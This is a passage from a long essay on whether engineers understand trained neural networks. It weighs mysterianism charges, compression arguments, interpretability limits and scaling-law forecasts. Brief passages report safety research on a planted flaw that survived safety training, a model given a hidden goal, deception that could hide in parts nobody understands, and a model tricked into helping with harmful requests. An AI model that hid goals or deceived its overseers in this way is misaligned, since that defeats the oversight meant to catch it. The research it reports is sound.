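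That experiment shows that a model can score well, even after safety training, and still behave in ways nobody would want. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces similar flaws, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

The chess engines and the fish support the conclusion's claim about new inputs. Its claim about algorithms would hold even if every program behaved identically. The two "exclusive or" networks described earlier work in different ways, but no test of their answers could tell them apart.

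### How strongly people put it

Sharkey and colleagues write that developers need only design the training process, and that "in almost all cases" they do not understand the mechanisms behind what a system learns to do. The paper has 29 authors from companies, universities and research groups, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By this definition, people can partly understand a network.

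Barez and colleagues write in their survey's abstract that people build powerful systems "without fully understanding how they work", but they drop "fully" in the introduction, which makes the claim stronger. The difference matters because almost nobody would deny the weaker version. Even Guest and colleagues, who reject the stronger one, don't say that anyone can predict everything a network will do.

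The companies that make the models use similar language. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The accompanying paper on weight-sparse transformers says that "we still understand very little" about neural networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," which reasons lie behind a model's choice of words when it summarises a financial document.

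The qualification in that sentence matters because the same essay describes several mechanisms that Anthropic's researchers had already traced. Amodei also compares AI systems to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Overall, he is closer to saying that people understand "very little" about how AI systems work than that they have "no idea".

Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Wattenberg makes the same point with a comparison to growing tomatoes. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, used the same image in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column in which AI's creators admit that they "don't fully understand it".

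Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". Understanding AI's review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, quotes their central claim that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". The reviewer agrees that developers can't design a model to follow instructions predictably, but rejects the book's forecast of catastrophe. People who accept that networks are grown can therefore still disagree about how dangerous the networks are.

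The comparison with plants helps with the first two premises because it separates setting the conditions from choosing the result. But in one respect it exaggerates how little the builders know. A gardener can't read the state of every cell in a plant or regrow it from the same seed with one condition changed, whereas engineers can do the equivalent with a network.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make the strongest claim. They write in their supplement that experts do not understand what goes on inside AIs, and that researchers haven't reached a thousandth of the understanding that engineers have of software they write themselves. They admit that nobody calculated this figure. The three premises don't support such a precise claim, because they concern what people can learn from the design and leave open how much people might learn by studying the trained network.

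According to the supplement, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US government in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems being opaque. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded that it wasn't true.

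### Whether ordinary software is any different

A sceptic might reply that nobody fully understands ordinary software either. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and no programmer has read them all. Its behaviour regularly surprises its developers, which is one reason it needs so many updates. The sceptic may ask why language models should be held to a stricter standard if people can still be said to understand operating systems.

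The objection is fair when applied to the weaker statements. Almost anything large is "not fully understood", and SE Gyges points out that people also use medicines without knowing exactly how they work at the molecular level. That makes it hard to accept Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

The objection is weaker against the claim about algorithms. Many people each understand part of an operating system, but someone who wants to know how it sorts a list of files can find the code, read it, and perhaps ask the person who wrote it. In Amodei's example, a character in a video game says a line because a programmer put it there. Nobody can look up how a language model finds a rhyme, because no programmer wrote that part. *Resources for Chapter 2*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, contrasts AI with "traditional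 handcrafted software".

Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and roughly how changing the number would change its play. But the engineers could not have predicted its moves by hand, because it examined far more positions than a person could. The reverse is often true of a chatbot, since almost anyone can guess how it will answer an easy question, but nobody may know what steps it takes to get there.

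Old software is the hardest case for this distinction. Suppose a company has lost the source code of its payroll program, and everyone who wrote it has left. The company still has the machine code, so its programmers know every instruction the computer will carry out, but they have to work backwards to find out how the program calculates overtime. SE Gyges notes that people normally reverse engineer things somebody else made, whereas the builders of neural networks have to reverse engineer their own product.

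The payroll programmers do have the advantage that somebody divided their program into parts that made sense to a person, so they can expect to find a section that deals with overtime. The builders of a neural network can't assume that it has such a section, because nobody divided it up in this way.

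## The argument that neural networks are already understood

The payroll programmers lack knowledge that somebody once had. Guest and colleagues, three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, deny that the builders of a neural network lack anything comparable. In a May 2026 preprint, they call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how these systems work. Alon Zakai, a computer scientist who blogs as kripken, quoted and answered many of their arguments in a long reply published in June.

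### What the builders know

Guest and colleagues start from what a network's builders chose. The builders know its structure and purpose, such as labelling photographs or continuing text. They also know which mathematical function they want it to approximate, because the training data pair inputs with target outputs.

Each unit in a neural network does essentially the same arithmetic as a logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical model. In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask, if people understand one unit, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

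They also deny that surprising behaviour is a sign of ignorance. Their example is a double pendulum, one pendulum swinging from the end of another. Physicists understand it and know its equations well, but nobody can predict where it will be much later, because a tiny difference in the starting position soon leads to a completely different path.

Guest and colleagues do think that people fail to understand one thing, the data that training has stored in the model. They compare a paper archive with a digital copy searched with a query language such as SQL. A historian might have a great deal to learn from the documents, but how paper and SQL work is already understood.

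Statisticians have made similar claims for decades. *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* describes the most common networks of its day as "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models" (discriminant models sort cases into classes). *The big deal about neural networks* (Cook, 2016) quotes a textbook by Brad Efron and Trevor Hastie that gives statisticians' first reaction as "What's the big deal?" Efron and Hastie allow that this reaction may be technically right, but add that networks solved problems on a far larger scale than statisticians were used to.

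*Bigger than a Blackbox*, by Hill, argues that a network might look mysterious even to people who know how it works because they expect to find familiar concepts in it. They look for units for a wet nose, ears and fur in a network that recognises dogs, and are puzzled when they can't find any. But a network need not use the features that people would list, and people may not use them either. They may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and it would be astonishing if those turned up inside a network. Hill concludes that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and just can't force the results into familiar concepts.

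Hill is right that the lack of a unit for wet noses isn't evidence that we don't understand the network. But a network may still have features of its own that are worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people, and they see this as a reason to study networks the way natural scientists study nature.

Hill also calls a network a "white box", which is a fair description of how easily researchers can look inside one. David Bau, who studies the insides of networks, told Persuasion that neuroscientists can take five years to look at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. Bau sees the challenge as making sense of all those signals.

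### The charge of mysterianism

The word "mysterianism" in the preprint's title comes from debates about consciousness. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that the brain produces consciousness by some natural process that human minds may be unable to grasp. *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) lists the main tenets of the view, including that a thing can exist even if nobody can know about it, that what people find intelligible depends on the minds they happen to have, and that "Mechanism provides the base standard for human intelligibility".

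By that standard, a neural network should be one of the last things anyone calls a mystery, because it is entirely a mechanism. Guest and colleagues make roughly this complaint. They think people have applied a doctrine about minds to machines whose mechanism is known.

Whether the label fits depends on what the person said. McGinn separates three strengths of mysterianism, according to whether something is certainly, probably or only possibly beyond what humans can know. One of the statements that the preprint attacks comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote of language models in 2023 that "we do not understand how they work". They were describing what people knew at the time. Zakai likewise sees no reason to think that any of it is an unsolvable mystery.

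The preprint also attacks a statement that does sound mysterian. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems warned of digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand". Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to the weakest version of McGinn's mysterianism, since they leave open whether some networks rely on concepts that no human could learn.

Guest and colleagues also offer an error theory, an explanation of why people believe something false. They say that "understanding" isn't a technical term in these statements, and that people have co-opted the word for a story that sells AI by mystifying it. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues make the broader complaint that AI companies' rhetoric harms universities much as the thinking of the tobacco and petroleum industries did.

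The commercial motive is plausible, because a product sounds powerful if even its makers don't understand it. Zakai accepts that chief executives may talk this way to raise the value of their companies. But a company can also have a financial reason to claim the opposite. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told officials that the black-box problem no longer existed when it was arguing against advocates of safety guidelines.

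The error theory is also a poor fit for some of the people who say networks are poorly understood. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an academic journal article, Ganguli (2026) writes that "we hardly understand how it works" and proposes to fix this with tools from physics and neuroscience. SE Gyges calls language models "glorified autocomplete", a label that would hardly help sell them, and still thinks that nobody understands how they do most of what they do. A motive for saying something also doesn't make it false, so the error theory is needed only if the rest of the argument works.

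### From one unit to many

Logistic regression estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. With a single measurement x, the formula is

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Suppose x is the number of hours a student spends preparing for an exam and p is the chance of passing. The chance is even when x equals μ, say 10 hours, and s sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. If s is 2, a student who prepares for 14 hours has a 0.88 chance of passing. This model is the same as a sigmoid unit with a weight of 1/s, or 0.5, and a bias of −μ/s, or −5.

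People understand this model in a fairly rich sense. The weight of 0.5 means that every extra hour multiplies the odds of passing by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The weight has that meaning because the input is hours of study. In a large network, most units take their inputs from other units, so a weight of 0.5 means very little until someone finds out what those other units respond to.

Logistic regression is also simpler to train. Its loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, so with ordinary data, gradient descent reaches the same weights from any starting point. Anyone with the data and the objective can therefore work out the trained model. Adding a layer of units between the input and the output removes that guarantee, and two training runs on the same data can end with different weights that compute different functions.

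A group of units can also do things that no single unit can, as Minsky and Papert showed with "exclusive or". Their result is easy to check for a logistic unit. Take one with two on/off inputs, and count its answer as "yes" when p is above 0.5, which happens when the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To compute "exclusive or", it would have to meet four conditions:

- both inputs off, answer no: b ≤ 0
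- only the first on, answer yes: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on, answer yes: w₂ + b > 0
- both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. The best the unit can do when trained on the four cases is to set its weights and bias to zero and answer 0.5 every time.

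Three logistic units can compute the exclusive or of two inputs. The first two units have weights of 20 on both inputs, with a bias of −10 for the first and −30 for the second. The first unit's output is then close to 1 when at least one input is on, and the second's only when both are. The third unit has a weight of 20 on the first unit, −20 on the second and a bias of −10, so its output is close to 1 only when exactly one input is on. For all four input combinations, the final output is within 0.0001 of the correct value.

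This small network partly supports Guest and colleagues' view. Someone who understands logistic regression could look at the nine numbers and work out the algorithm in a few minutes, without any new science. But they would still have to work it out, because whether "at least one" and "both" combine into "exclusive or" depends on how the units are connected. Zakai adds that a group of units can in principle carry out any algorithm, so the wiring of a large network could be doing a vast number of things.

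The example also bears on the preprint's claim that networks "can only but provide correlations". In "exclusive or", neither input alone correlates with the answer, because the answer is yes half the time whether that input is on or off. The network gets every case right by combining the inputs. Someone could reply that the answer correlates with the combination, but "correlation" would then cover every possible relation between inputs and outputs, including a calculator's, and the term would not help identify what kind of process a network is.

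### Pendulums and gases

Zakai agrees that people can understand a system, such as a double pendulum, without being able to predict everything it does. This is a problem for stricter standards of understanding. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, count prediction of a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs as a mark of understanding, but under a strict version of that test, nobody would understand a double pendulum.

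But a pendulum is hard to predict because nobody can measure its starting position exactly, whereas a network's weights and input are known exactly, and anyone who wants to know its output can run it. (Chatbots usually add some randomness when choosing words, but engineers can turn that off.) Researchers can't yet explain why a network gives the output it does, or tell in advance what kinds of input will make it go wrong.

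Zakai thinks a gas is a better comparison. Physicists knew the laws of motion for a single particle long before they developed statistical mechanics, which works out what those laws imply for enormous numbers of particles. It explains, for example, that halving a gas's volume at the same temperature doubles its pressure because the molecules hit each stretch of wall twice as often. Temperature is a property of the molecules as a group, so no single molecule has one. Physicists learned all this without revising the laws of motion, yet they would say they understood gases better afterwards.

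That is a good answer to the suggestion that understanding one unit is enough. Ganguli hopes that similar physics will show how large networks learn and compute. Averages work well for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable. Networks are harder because training gives each unit its own weights and perhaps its own function. A theory of the average unit might explain how quickly networks learn without explaining how a particular network finds a rhyme.

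### Databases and compression

Guest and colleagues say that databases and neural networks "exclusively house data". They write that "More data is what changed" between the networks of 1988 and those of today. By their account, networks used nine thousand data points in 1988, the 14 million images in ImageNet by 2018, and nearly everything people can reach on the internet by 2025.

This argument has some merit. A model can name the capital of France because the answer appeared in its training text, and GPT-4 counted to 30 more reliably than to 29 presumably because people write "30" more often. The training data is a good place to start when explaining either fact.

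However, a large model can't store all its training text. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned from about 20 tokens for each of its weights. A model has to compress the text, as Guest and colleagues acknowledge, and there are many ways to do that. General-purpose methods look for repeated patterns regardless of content, as CERT.at (2025) explains. They contain no list of English words and would process a novel and a spreadsheet the same way.

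Other methods exploit what the data are about. Zakai borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who has called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. If a file contained a million examples of arithmetic, the best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The program could recreate every example in the file and also do sums that were never in it. Calling it "compressed data" would be accurate but would leave out the most interesting thing about it, which is that it can do arithmetic.

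Some networks do seem to move from storing examples towards something more like the calculator. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that at first only memorise their training data and then, quite abruptly, start to get new examples right. Their internal complexity typically falls as this happens, whereas a database that shrank would normally lose answers.

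Zakai also replies to the point about SQL that people understand it because people wrote it, but nobody wrote the method by which a network looks things up. A chess database, for example, might store positions and who went on to win. Suppose its developer secretly adds a feature, so that when a position isn't in the database, the program tries all the possible moves two deep and reports a win if they all lead to one. The user sees only an answer and, even after reading every record in the database, couldn't tell whether it came from the records or the search, or how deep the search went.

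The same data can also produce different networks. Zakai points out that larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better, and that architecture matters too. These differences would be hard to explain if the stored data were the only unknown.

### The function the builders asked for

For "exclusive or", the builders know the target function completely. It has four cases, and a person who knows them can choose the weights by hand. For recognising dogs or continuing a piece of text, they have only examples, and nobody has a formula that turns pixels into "dog". If engineers knew a language model's target function completely, they might be able to work out the weights from it, but according to Quanta Magazine, researchers "have no idea how to choose a good set of values in advance".

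The examples also cover only what is in the training data, which is how chess engines with identical scores could play so differently. Zakai adds that even if we trained a network only on the games of someone who looks two moves ahead, we wouldn't know how far ahead the network looks, because it might have memorised the games.

Guest has criticised a related idea, that anyone who can remake human cognition in a computer can explain it. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, includes this idea in a family of views called "makeism". The two papers don't contradict each other, because a model of a mind may differ from the mind, whereas a network is the thing its builders made.

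But the history of porcelain in *Modern Alchemy* raises a problem for the preprint's argument. Potters in the Chinese city of Jingdezhen made porcelain for centuries while Europeans tried to copy it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. In letters home in 1712 and 1722, the Jesuit missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles described the method in detail. Their readers could have learned a lot about making porcelain without learning why firing turns the mixture hard and translucent. Similarly, knowing how to train a network leaves open why training produces the results it does.

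### The word and the facts

Much of this dispute is about words. Guest and colleagues use "mechanistic" to mean the implementation, whereas *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it for the more demanding project of linking particular components and patterns of activity to capacities such as translating or answering arithmetic questions.

"Understand" is just as ambiguous. Guest and colleagues hold that experts understand once they grasp the principles, while Zakai treats understanding as a matter of degree. Zakai thinks their definition is one of several valid ways scientists use the word.

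It helps to replace the word "understood" with narrower questions. Both sides agree that experts can write down every operation in a language model but can't predict everything it will do. Guest and colleagues go as far as to say that all computational systems behave in ways that people can't predict or control. They don't claim to be able to list the steps by which a given large model finds a rhyme, but they would attribute whatever is missing to the data.

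The factual dispute is over that last answer, because it assumes that a trained network contains nothing else worth describing. The arguments about compression count heavily against this assumption, but they don't show that large models use sophisticated algorithms. Zakai concedes that small networks often seem limited to correlations and simple pattern matching. Large ones might turn out to do little more than statistics on a huge amount of text, but Zakai argues that this is an unproven hypothesis for researchers to test.

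In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill, and argued that a visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. In the preprint, Guest and colleagues relate this gap to the links between Marr's levels. They also make the substantive claim that the gap is impossible to bridge in principle, in both engineered and biological systems. Zakai takes them to be talking about thoughts and feelings, and agrees that nobody will find those by inspecting a network. The claim would be false if it were about algorithms, because the nine numbers in the "exclusive or" network are enough to work out that the network checks for "at least one but not both".

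Zakai also concedes that people know what networks are for and how their arithmetic works, and calls this a fundamental level of understanding. Zakai rejects the inference from "we don't know how networks work" to "they could be conscious", and strongly agrees with Guest and colleagues that scientists shouldn't use networks in place of human participants in studies. Guest and colleagues concede that people don't understand the data inside a trained model. If storing that data involves a method that emerged in training and that nobody wrote down, they have conceded that people don't understand most of what interpretability researchers say they are looking for.

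## The argument that only the design can be explained compactly

Some researchers accept that nobody can say how a large trained network does what it does, but doubt that there is a readable explanation to find. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made this case in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They argue that people understand the code that builds and trains a network, because it is short and students learn it in an ordinary course. But they think a trained network with a complicated skill may have no description short enough for a person to take in. In that case, anyone who looked for its learned algorithm would end up with another very long list, like the list of weights.

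### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

The argument depends on compressibility, or how far a description can be shortened without losing information. The first million digits of pi fill hundreds of pages, but a program of a few lines can print them. No program that short can print a telephone directory of the same length, because nobody can work out one person's number from another's.

Skills differ in this way too. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but Lillicrap and Kording say that a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. No such short set of rules is known for the board game Go. If a game lasted 800 moves and offered 100 reasonable choices at each, there would be 100^800, or 10^1600, possible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would barely help, because 5 × 10^1599 would remain. People have long written instructional books about Go, but any small set of rules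 leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network often has no short description because the world is full of facts that can't be deduced from a principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know something about each. A network that matched them would need to store a similar number of facts, and a complete description of the network would have to include them. Lillicrap and Kording apply the same reasoning to brains, which are the paper's main concern.

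They also cite attempts to shrink networks by training a small one to imitate a large one. Networks that classify ImageNet photographs could not easily be shrunk below about 100,000 weights, and even at that size they were meaningless to a human reader.

Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding is whether someone could write the network by hand. If researchers had a good language for describing what trained networks do, programmers could use it to build a strong Go player without training one. Nobody has written a whole network of that kind by hand, but Chris Olah's team did so for a small part of InceptionV1, its curve detectors. That success is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view, because they expect short descriptions wherever the world is simple. A curve is easier to describe than a balloon because it looks much the same in every photograph.

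### Studying networks from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott applied similar reasoning to large language models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have used a far smaller model.

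That inference is weaker than it looks, because a network can need hundreds of weights to do something as simple as squaring a number accurately. A network's size limits how long its shortest description can be, but that description may be much shorter than the network. Interpretability researchers can also explain one capability at a time, as Cummins recommended for functional analysis in general, so they don't need to cover a whole model in one paragraph.

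Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger case when they discuss exceptions. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a summary leaves these out first. A system is also most likely to do something dangerous in unusual cases. Their best example is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

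Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists do when they explain behaviour without tracking each neuron. For networks, the equivalent approach is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many units that is associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour. This can show that the pattern affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't reveal the steps by which the model answers a question.

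Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, has come to a more moderate position. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that it had once seemed possible to "understand everything important" in these models, perhaps even what every neuron does. That hope "hasn't really panned out", because the models turned out to be too messy. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone, since the deception could always be in a part nobody has understood.

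Nanda still thinks the partial methods are worth having. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and the fastest team had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. In another comparison, the same tool did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful requests, and Hendrycks and Hiscott count this against the field. Nanda instead concludes from that work that simple probes can be very effective. They detected harmful prompts even when the user had tricked the model into helping, because information about the harm was still present in its earlier layers. Nanda warns against being too impressed, since few people have yet tried to fool the probes.

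### What a theory of the design can predict

If only the design has a compact explanation, it matters how much that explanation can predict. The best-known predictions come from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. According to CoRecursive, a podcast about software, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on new text falls as a power law in computing power, data and number of weights. For a model with N weights and plenty of data, their formula is

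L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

A model with 100 million weights should have a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion weights about 2.38. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token (e^−L) therefore rises from about 6% to 9%. Another tenfold increase in weights brings the loss to 1.99. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.84, so the drops get smaller, from 0.45 to 0.38.

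Kaplan and colleagues found the exponent 0.076 by training many models and fitting a curve, and nobody has derived it from the architecture. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of work to Kepler fitting the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. They argue that the equivalent of Newton's theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is on its way. Besides empirical laws, their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, better methods for choosing training settings, and behaviour that recurs in very different systems.

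One family of solvable networks leaves out the nonlinear functions. The smallest useful member has two weights, a and b, one after the other, so that an input x produces the output abx. Suppose we train it to return its input, which requires ab = 1. With an input of 1, a loss of ½(1 − ab)² and very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

- a changes at the rate b(1 − ab)
- b changes at the rate a(1 − ab)

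If the two weights start out equal, their product p changes at the rate 2p(1 − p). Starting from a = b = 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The loss therefore barely changes at first, then drops suddenly. The equations explain the delay, because each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, and both start very small.

This explains something about training that would be hard to get from the finished weights. But it explains how fast the network learns, in a case where we already know what it will learn. Simon and colleagues want their theory to predict averages and other broad statistics, not everything about a network. They compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which studies what is inside a particular network, to biology.

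They also give reasons to doubt that people understand the design as well as Lillicrap and Kording suggest. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, and networks learn better than classical theories can explain. Students may know what each line of the training code does without knowing why the whole procedure works.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this second kind of ignorance learning opacity. People don't understand how a network's weights developed during training, although they wrote the training rule and can record every step. Stein and Raidl distinguish this from prediction opacity, which is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network relies on.

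Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, just as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Training also involves feedback. In the two-weight network, increasing a makes b grow faster, which in turn makes a grow faster. With billions of weights, nobody can solve the resulting equations. The outcome also depends on the training data, which Simon and colleagues say "have defied simple characterization". Stein and Raidl think some learning opacity may be irreducible, because engineers couldn't remove these properties without changing how networks learn.

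The rule for training a network can therefore be very short while the process it sets off is hard to explain. Guest and colleagues might compare this to the double pendulum, whose equations people understand even though they can't predict its path. The comparison would be fair if the only question were whether people know the rule, but researchers also want to know which broad features of the outcome they can predict, and the theory of that is at an early stage.

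### When the loss stopped following the trend

OpenAI provided an unusual check on such forecasts in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, its leading model of 2022. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), gives them as log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token.

Pachocki describes pretraining, the basic stage of training, as building a "compressor". *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains the connection between prediction and compression, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence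 post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. In bits per token, the loss fell from 1.43 to 1.10. But decompressing the text requires the model and all its weights, and nobody has summarized those weights as well as training has summarized text.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in resources brings a smaller drop than the one before.

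Scaling laws describe what happens when engineers enlarge a model and otherwise leave the recipe alone, so this doesn't refute them. Better data or a better architecture can put a model on a different scaling curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such changes by combining each year's public datasets with each year's public recipes, from 2019 to 2025. In small training runs, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

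There may also be an ordinary explanation for the timing. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of the measurements, though the blog's author doubts it. If gw is right, someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI's projects might have foreseen the change, but no one could have foreseen it from the formula alone.

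### From a loss to a list of capabilities

We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. The loss is an average over many tokens, and improvements in different skills can lower it by the same amount. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit that completes a sum. A model that can't add and guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on that token. Learning to add would remove almost all of this, but the average would fall by only 0.0023, about a tenth of the yearly improvement that Cotra and Denain measured before 2026. A second model that started with the same average loss could reach the same new loss by getting slightly better at punctuation, without learning to add.

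*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

Later stages of training also change what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining hardly improved between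 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more.

Loss is still a rough guide to capability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that it measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how closely the two go together. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have new and transformative abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". This is a serious limitation for explaining networks by their design alone, because the best quantitative theory of the design forecasts loss, and Pachocki can't tell from the loss which skills a model will have.

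### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is most convincing about facts. A model that can answer many questions about balloons must store many facts about them. But the procedure for using a long list of facts can be short. A telephone directory can't be compressed much, yet it's easy to explain how to find a number in it, because the names are in alphabetical order. A researcher who found out how a language model retrieves the colour of a balloon would have explained something important about the model without compressing the facts it stores. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this in brains. They hope that people can understand how incompressible data turn into computation even if they can't summarise the data.

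Go is a harder case, because skill at Go doesn't divide neatly into facts and a method for looking them up. But people can sometimes learn a useful idea from a network even when nobody could write down its whole skill. Nanda described a study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess better than any human. Researchers found positions that it could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and used them to teach the grandmasters one of its strategic concepts. The grandmasters said afterwards that they had learned something new. Nanda knows of no other example like it and thinks chess is easier than most subjects.

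Lillicrap and Kording accept that incomplete, or lossy, descriptions of this kind can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements, but doubt that one could work as a model of a complex skill. Their doubt is reasonable if "work" means playing Go at full strength, but an explanation doesn't usually have to perform the skill it explains. An account of how the heart's valves keep blood flowing one way is a good explanation even though nobody could build a heart from it. However, a lossy explanation can't provide the guarantee that Nanda has given up on, since the missing detail might include the one case that matters.

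Researchers have to examine a given network to find out how much of it has a short description, and failing to find one proves very little. The digits of pi look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them, yet a short program can generate them. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out the length of the shortest description of every string of digits. Lillicrap and Kording call their view a conjecture. They write that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that researchers might look for a proof that this is impossible.

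## What brains and microprocessors show about knowing the parts

Neuroscientists study computing systems that nobody designed, and in a few small animals they now know nearly all the connections between neurons. A complete map of these connections, called a connectome, is the closest thing a nervous system has to a list of weights, so it can be used to test how much a list of parts explains. Computer chips allow a different test. Engineers already know how chips work, so they can check the results of applying neuroscientists' methods to them.

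### A worm with 302 neurons

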